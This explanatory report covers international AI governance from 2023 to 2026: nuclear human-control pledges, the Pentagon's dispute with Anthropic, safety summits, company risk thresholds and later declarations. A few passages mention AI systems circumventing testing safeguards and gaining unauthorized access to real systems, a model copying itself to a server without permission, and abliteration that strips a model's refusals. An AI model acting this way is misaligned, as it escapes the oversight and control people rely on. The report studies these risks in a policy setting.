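The United States and China agreed on a much narrower question. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

This is close to what Sunstein calls agreement on particulars. Neither president had much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, and they did not need a shared theory of human control, or even a common reason, to agree. An American president might want to protect the authority of elected leaders, while the Chinese Communist Party insists on its own command of the armed forces.

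The statement had no inspections, definitions or penalties. Inspectors would struggle to verify it because they would have to examine each country's most secret command systems, and someone could change the software after they left. So it probably committed the two governments to little that they weren't already doing. But it let each government cite the other's public promise, and it gave their officials a starting point for more detailed talks.

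It is also still unclear how much of this decision "human control" covers. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, with AI software identifying the missiles and recommending a response. The president would make the decision, but most of what the president knew would have come from the software. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted a computer's report of an American attack and told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, but a commitment that covers only the final decision would not require a human in his role.

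Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and the statement did not bind his successor. It is unclear whether President Trump and Xi have reaffirmed it. The Senate committee's 2026 defense bill would write the American half of the promise into law by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill does not include one senator's proposal to prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets.

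### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In Washington, the dispute over human control concerned the terms of a contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare."

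That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations in detail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency might legally buy many separate records about millions of people, and AI could combine them into a detailed profile of each one.

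Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026, that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions or label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

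Both sides could say they supported human control over force. The Pentagon's directive required human judgment. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military said that people made the final decisions when it used AI tools in its conflict with Iran. The restriction on autonomous warfare may therefore have ruled out little of what the military was already doing with Claude. The two sides disagreed about who should decide what human control requires, and whether the answer could change without the supplier's consent.

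The government had a good argument on that point, because elected officials and the officers under them are accountable for military decisions, unlike a company's executives. A commander could also face a dangerous delay if a supplier disputed the meaning of "autonomous" during an operation. Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product and had never objected to a particular operation. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought a different model.

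Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for the company. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government first suggested that Anthropic might have secret access to deployed models, but backed away from this claim. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company. Lin found this hard to believe, since Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security and his department kept negotiating with it after the ban. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

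The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on September 25, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk in its systems. The majority saw assessing the risks of new technology as part of the defense secretary's job. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, weighing possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

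The two rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, and they leave open how much human control a weapon needs. Congress could settle more of this than the courts. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that a pending defense bill would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The Senate committee's rules on supervising and stopping the military's autonomous weapons would apply whoever supplied the software, so they would not depend on one company's contract or its willingness to lose a customer.

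## Frontier AI summits and company safety thresholds, 2023 to 2025

The Geneva talks dealt only with weapons, but some governments had begun to worry that civilian AI could also cause mass casualties. In 2023 Britain started a series of summits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At Bletchley Park, the United States and China signed the same declaration. In Seoul, companies promised not to build or release models with intolerable risks, and each company decided for itself which risks were intolerable. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

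### The Bletchley Declaration

On November 1, 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional." They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned both misuse and the danger of people failing to control a model. Their joint statement was significant at a time when many researchers considered talk of catastrophe a distraction from present harms.

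The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration said little about what to do about AI's risks. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on them, which suited both governments that wanted new laws and those that wanted none. The declaration also let each country classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks." The EU, then negotiating its AI Act, could take this as support for regulating by level of risk. China could keep its rules for chatbots, which include censorship. The United States could rely on companies' voluntary promises and an executive order President Biden had signed two days earlier. The declaration mentions human rights but not the "democratic values" in the OECD's principles.

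The governments didn't define a dangerous level of ability, choose any tests or make anyone responsible for checking models. They also left out military AI and the question of whether developers should publish their models' weights, which divided them.

A smaller group agreed to something more specific the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and several AI companies that supported working together on testing new models. China isn't on the list. British ministers had said beforehand that some sessions would be only for like-minded countries, so China's absence doesn't necessarily mean that it left when the agreement became more specific.

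### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at the next summit, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to do eight things:

1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate," before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and check whether a model has reached them.
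3. Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Explain what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme," it will not develop or deploy the model at all if nothing can keep the risks below the threshold.
5. Keep improving its ability to do all this.
6. Give staff the responsibility and resources to carry it out.
7. Report publicly on its progress, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.
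8. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all."

The fourth commitment is unusually strong for a voluntary text, but its strength depends on the threshold, which each company sets for itself. Companies were supposed to take input from "trusted actors," including their home governments "as appropriate," and to give examples of intolerable situations. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had passed a threshold, but did not agree on who should do so. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had no common, precise definition.

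Companies could choose between risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given amount of harm may be, and capability thresholds, which limit what a model may be able to do before its developer must take further precautions. Risk thresholds address the harm directly, but estimating the chance of an attack that has never happened is very difficult. Most companies chose capability thresholds and used words like "significantly" to describe how much help to an attacker was too much.

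Suppose 20 of a model's users would try to make a biological weapon, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. That tenfold increase sounds significant, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds rises by only about 1 in 550. If a successful attack would kill a million people, that rise amounts to about 1,800 expected deaths. One company could reasonably call this intolerable, and another could call it a minor addition to existing risks.

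The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries would develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons. According to the law firm Freshfields, China did not join them, and the 27 countries aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance published its own commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strikingly similar to Seoul's on testing, transparency and internal organization. But they didn't ask companies to set a threshold at which they would stop. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, joined the Seoul commitments days before the Paris summit.

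### Four versions of the same promise

The table compares how four developers addressed the risk of biological weapons in 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, did not sign in Seoul. It wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as guidance for developers in general.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
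| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Meaningful help for novices to create a known threat | Significant help that makes poorly resourced actors much more able to cause mass casualties | A "red line" for intolerable harm, with a "yellow line" as an earlier warning |
| Test | Experts probe the model; people attempt tasks with and without it; automated tasks | Automated tests, followed by closer study with experts | "Early warning" tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold | Mostly question sets on biology and laboratory work |
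| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils | The developer |
| What follows | Filters on answers, access controls and stronger protection against theft | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | A documented safety case before general release, and stronger security | Controlled release past the yellow line; suspension past the red line |
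| Exceptions | Can weaken safeguards if a rival passes the threshold without equivalent ones | Can adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones | Says that security measures are worth less if rivals don't adopt them | Where the model runs and who might misuse it also affect the judgment |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a similar worry, that an amateur could become dangerous with expert help, but they measure that help differently. OpenAI compares a model with the tools that people had in 2021. A developer that instead compared its model with other current chatbots could find that it added nothing, even if all these chatbots together had made an attack much easier.

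The companies' requirements for safeguards are as open to interpretation as their thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make the final decision on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A forum review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

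The exceptions for competition weaken the promise most because they let Anthropic and OpenAI do less just after a competitor has released a risky model, when a company is most tempted to release one too. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked OpenAI's exception to growing commercial pressure. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competition.

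Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on their thresholds in 2025. In May, Anthropic added its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its biology threshold. In July, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent. That month, Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

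### Who published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies in late 2025. None of the twelve was Chinese, and six of the first 16 Seoul signatories, including Samsung and Zhipu, were not among them. xAI met the Paris deadline, but with a draft that covered only models it had not started developing.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve policies in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 52 percent. Hardly any company put a number on how much risk it would accept. The scores partly reflect SaferAI's view that AI companies should follow methods from industries with decades of accident data, which AI companies don't have.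 But a company has less excuse for ignoring a practice that a competitor already follows.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, although companies had promised in Seoul to do so. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" but did not include the details.

Independent experts might not have produced a common answer either. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts didn't agree on what companies should do after a model passes a threshold, but they widely agreed that the computing power used in training should not be the only basis for judging a risk unacceptable. Outsiders can check computing power fairly easily, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

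### How the policies changed

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, before either summit, and has revised it eight times. In its account of the policy's first year, the company admitted several shortfalls. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic responded partly by changing the rules, for example extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued, plausibly, that rushing made the tests worse, but the longer interval also made the policy easier to follow.

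On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard those safeguards had to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees working under a foreign government's control. Anthropic explained that an amateur was more likely to misuse a public model than to steal one. That is a reasonable argument for this threshold, but the timing makes it look as if the company changed the standard because it would soon have to meet it.

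The largest revision came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did, apart from the exception for careless rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

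Anthropic still promises to delay its most advanced models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. The policy doesn't require a delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

This is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul not to deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the threshold. The Seoul text does allow a company's approach to "evolve" if it explains why, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. But the clause covers changes in how companies meet the commitments, and reading it as permission to drop one would be generous. GovAI, a British research organization, takes a more favorable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better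 than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons and well-funded teams of experts.

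In June 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, a model it also released to the public with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. This precaution required fairly little extra work because Anthropic had already built the required safeguards for earlier models.

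The higher threshold was harder to judge. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The results suggest that the model could sometimes replace rare expertise, though six teams are too few to show how often.

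But when five teams used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic attacks, every plan had critical gaps. Experts found that the model rarely produced truly new ideas, was too optimistic, and sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it. Anthropic concluded that the model was near the higher threshold but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models."

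The conclusion also depended on wording that Anthropic had changed two weeks earlier:

| | February 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with experts | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need |
| Possible harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

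The new wording requires more help from the model but less harm from the weapon. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success." That sounds much like significant help, so under the February wording Anthropic would have had a harder time arguing that the model's help fell short, although it could still have argued that the resulting harm would not go far beyond COVID-19. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new threshold considers only whether a model replaces scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help. Anthropic said the change more closely tracked the danger it was worried about.

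Anthropic restricted Fable 5's answers on advanced biology anyway, and gave only vetted users access to the unrestricted abilities, so the decision probably made little difference to what the public could do with the model. It mattered more for security. For models past the higher threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry protect weights well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing them. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a determined and sophisticated state might have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's unrestricted abilities. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have fallen short of its own recommendation, but wouldn't have broken a binding commitment.

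In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty." *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model was probably below the higher threshold. But it noted that the decision relied on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its claims about these weapons. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

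Developers also have trouble showing that a model is below a threshold in areas other than biology. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out that a model had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking.

### The EU turns "systemic risk" into duties

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. It defines this risk broadly, to cover large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

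Under the code, a developer describes levels of danger for each risk in measurable terms, including at least one level that its models have not reached. It then tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable with a margin for error, and sends the European Commission a report by the time it releases the model. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. It must involve independent evaluators unless it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe. It must also report serious incidents, within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious security breach. Unlike California's law, the code treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt.

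Developers still choose their own levels, as in Seoul, but the Commission can question those choices and fine companies that break the Act. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also recognize that they will often need measures that are "at least the state of the art," so if one developer finds a better safeguard, others may have to match it. Under OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, a company could justify doing less by pointing to a careless rival.

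Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, though Google warned that the code and the Act might slow Europe's development of AI and expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. No major Chinese developer signed.

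One more major developer signed the chapter on catastrophic risk than signed the rest of the code. One likely reason is that the chapter asked for things most of these companies were already doing or had promised in Seoul to do. The chapters on transparency and copyright could have helped authors and publishers sue the companies.

### The Paris summit

France and India chaired the next summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit rather than a safety summit. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy." They also wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, avoid excessive market concentration, protect workers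 and limit AI's energy use. They praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but their statement contained none of the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

The United States did not sign and gave no detailed explanation. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said American AI would stay free of "ideological bias."

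Britain refused to sign for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain agreed with much of the rest of the statement and signed separate summit statements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also wanted more attention to security risks, called the summit a missed opportunity.

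Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute was already doing much of this work, so the announcement mainly clarified what it would leave out. In June the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security." The center nevertheless kept testing models for hacking and biological risks.

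### Why the consensus broke

Vagueness alone can't explain why the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was about as vague. Britain complained that the Paris statement lacked clarity, but the Bletchley text, which Britain had written, was no clearer about how countries would govern AI together.

The content had changed more since Bletchley, where governments concentrated on severe risks from the most capable models. In Paris, they focused mostly on access, jobs, competition and the environment. Britain's complaint about national security fits this change, as does the American refusal to sign, because the Trump administration had rejected "inclusive" and "sustainable" as political goals at home. Many of the governments that signed probably found these words as uncontroversial as "safe."

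The change of government in Washington was probably the main reason the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. Trump had taken office three weeks before the summit and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Biden's officials had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and they would probably have signed in Paris too, perhaps after asking for more on security. It's less clear that the new administration would have accepted a statement devoted to safety, given what Vance said about safety.

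Britain had also changed government, in July 2024, but the new Labour government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and was about as interested in AI safety as its predecessor. Some critics suspected that it refused to sign to stay close to the United States, which the government denied. Its stated reasons are consistent with its earlier policy, but it might have accepted a weak statement if the United States had signed.

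## Frontier AI declarations and rules in 2026

The next summit was in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States and Britain signed the declaration, as did China. Three later texts were more demanding and had fewer signatories. On September 21, a group of national leaders issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On November 9, governments and companies convened by President Emmanuel Macron agreed to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

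| | New Delhi declaration | Call for Control | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | President Trump and AI companies, six of which the White House named in December | Nine countries and nine companies, on the Dutch government's list |
| Who stayed out | No leading AI power | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Other governments are not parties; Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six | US, China, Google, Meta |
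| Firmest duty | None | None for the signatories themselves | Safety teams and outside auditors by December 31 | Disclose known risks; be able to shut models down |
| Main qualifiers | Every project is voluntary | "Explore creating" an institution | Voluntary, with minimum standards still to come | "Within their control"; "where appropriate" |
| Means of checking | None | A possible future institution | Auditors whom the companies hire | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

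### New Delhi and the September call

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, and the declaration deals mostly with who benefits from AI. Safety is one of its seven themes, which also include skills, science and access to computing power. The governments endorsed several projects, all voluntary, including a charter on spreading AI more widely. Any government would struggle to break this declaration, because none promised to do anything by a certain date or to a certain standard.

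Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States signed the summit's declaration anyway, so it presumably didn't regard the declaration as governance. A year earlier it had refused to sign a Paris statement with many of the same themes. India's role as host may have made a difference, since during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain.

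Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland started the September call. It launched with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two of the leaders were Finnish, and one was Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission.

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders began by stating that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They also affirmed that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control," without the qualifiers that the OECD and UNESCO had attached to that principle.

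The leaders' requests leave more open, including whether the law should require testing. They asked companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing," which news reports described as a call for mandatory testing. A government could cite this request in support of a law, but the leaders addressed it to companies, which can make testing mandatory for their own staff without one. They asked governments for common standards, shared reports of serious incidents and wider access to expertise, but not for legislation.

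The leaders also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They didn't propose any thresholds, although ministers had promised in Seoul in 2024 to develop some.

The institution would build on existing UN bodies, which have no such powers. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, where a UN scientific panel released its preliminary report. They see growing international convergence in these efforts. But the United States and Paraguay voted against the General Assembly's appointment of the panel's 40 members in February. The US would probably object more strongly to an institution that verifies what American companies do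 than to a panel that only writes reports.

By September 22, the number of signatory countries had risen to 21. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Britain probably didn't lack interest, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published on September 23, reported that France had not yet signed and warned against treating a missing signature as opposition to the principle. Seven weeks later, France hosted a declaration that cited the September call approvingly. It is unclear whether France ever signed the call.

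### What the Paris Call requires

The signatories of the Paris Call made broad commitments to develop a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, to hold everyone involved in AI responsible according to their role, and to share information about incidents. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the full text, in which some duties are much firmer than others.

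Developers promised to have "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control." How much this covers depends on where a model is running:

| Where the model is running | Can its developer shut it down? |
|---|---|
| On the developer's own computers | Yes |
| On a cloud provider's computers | Probably, depending on the contract |
| On a customer's own computers | Often not without the customer's help |
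| On the computer of anyone who downloaded published weights | No |
| On the computer of someone who stole the weights | No |
| On a server to which the model copied itself without permission | Not unless the developer can get at that server |

The qualifier "within their control" partly reflects a real limit. Mistral and Black Forest Labs have published the weights of some of their models, and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing them, so none of these companies could honestly have promised to shut down every copy. But the signatories also named loss of control as one of the risks that most concerned them, and the qualifier seems to exclude that case, so a developer that lost control of a model could say that it had kept its promise.

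The Paris promise also doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to use the mechanism to stop it. The companies that made the Seoul commitments had at least agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. The Paris text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of the mechanism, so a company might argue that limiting a model's internet access is enough.

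The requirement that the mechanisms also work "during training and internal use" is probably the most useful part, because some of the worst risks could arise before release.

The promise on outside evaluation has more qualifiers. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements." Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, so existing practice was fairly demanding for them. But a developer that had never admitted an outside evaluator could use the same words to justify still not admitting one.

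Another sentence appears stronger. It commits all the signatories to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation," and doesn't limit this to what is appropriate. If a company refused to admit evaluators, a campaigner could cite that sentence and the company could cite the other one. The company would probably have the better argument, because lawyers usually let a specific provision prevail over a general one. The commitment also covers only standards that national authorities have "established or recognized," so there is nothing to comply with in a country that has none.

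Only some of the verbs create promises. Developers "commit" without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, though the text doesn't specify whether they must tell the public or only a regulator. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open models, for instance by abliteration (editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests), and "recognize the importance" of monitoring, internal testing and protection for their own researchers.

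Governments committed to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels to report concerns about systemic risks. This is their easiest commitment to check, since an employee can find out whether such a channel exists. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing warnings across borders would help and what it might cover. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format, but did not settle who decides what is sensitive. Anthropic's redactions of METR's work suggest that this decision could greatly affect what is published.

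The governments' published texts differ. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same list without that word. Neither version requires anyone to verify anything, so the difference has no immediate consequence. The omission may be left over from an earlier draft.

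*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks teeth. CeSIA has a point, though penalties would have been a lot to expect from a declaration that the parties announced after a single meeting. They could more easily have named one ability that would require a developer to stop, or set a deadline for each company to have its shutdown mechanism. Either would have let outsiders see who had kept the promise.

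### Who signed in Paris, and what the others signed

The first reports listed six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list of November 10 adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. News stories later that day still gave the original six, but the Dutch list of nine is probably more current, because the signatories had announced that the declaration was open to new endorsements.

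The number of companies is less certain because the Canadian and Dutch lists differ. Nine companies appear on both: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Sakana AI of Japan, which is missing from the Dutch list without explanation. It also names four supporters from civil society, including LawZero, the organization of the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

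Only five of the 20 countries that launched the September call are on the Dutch list. The 15 missing include Germany, Spain, Singapore and South Africa. This is weak evidence that countries drop out when a text becomes more detailed. About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting, in Paris or by video, and governments that weren't there may not have signed yet. Britain and Japan stayed out of the September call but joined the more detailed Paris one.

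US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. A week later the US signed a different text, the San Francisco Declaration, with nine other countries including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. It aims to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The American government was therefore willing to make international agreements to keep AI out of the wrong hands, but had been much less willing to join other governments in setting expectations for American developers.

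Google also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on December 4 that Google and Nvidia had signed them along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories promise a "human-centred approach," which commits a company to less than a shutdown mechanism does. But Google and Meta had also agreed to duties with set dates in Washington, so a general dislike of commitments doesn't explain why they stayed out of the Paris Call. They may have preferred to deal with their own government, which hadn't signed the Paris Call.

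### How the American "voluntary framework" works

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed federal agencies to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and disclaims any licensing requirement. It could satisfy both companies that feared a licensing system and officials who wanted to see new models early.

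The government soon showed that it could stop a release anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until July 1. Export controls normally restrict which technologies a company may provide to foreigners, so they are a powerful tool against an AI company whose public chatbot has users all over the world. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

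Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, recounts these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. A company can still decline to show the government a model, but the Commerce Department may block the model after launch, when customers already depend on it, so asking first is safer.

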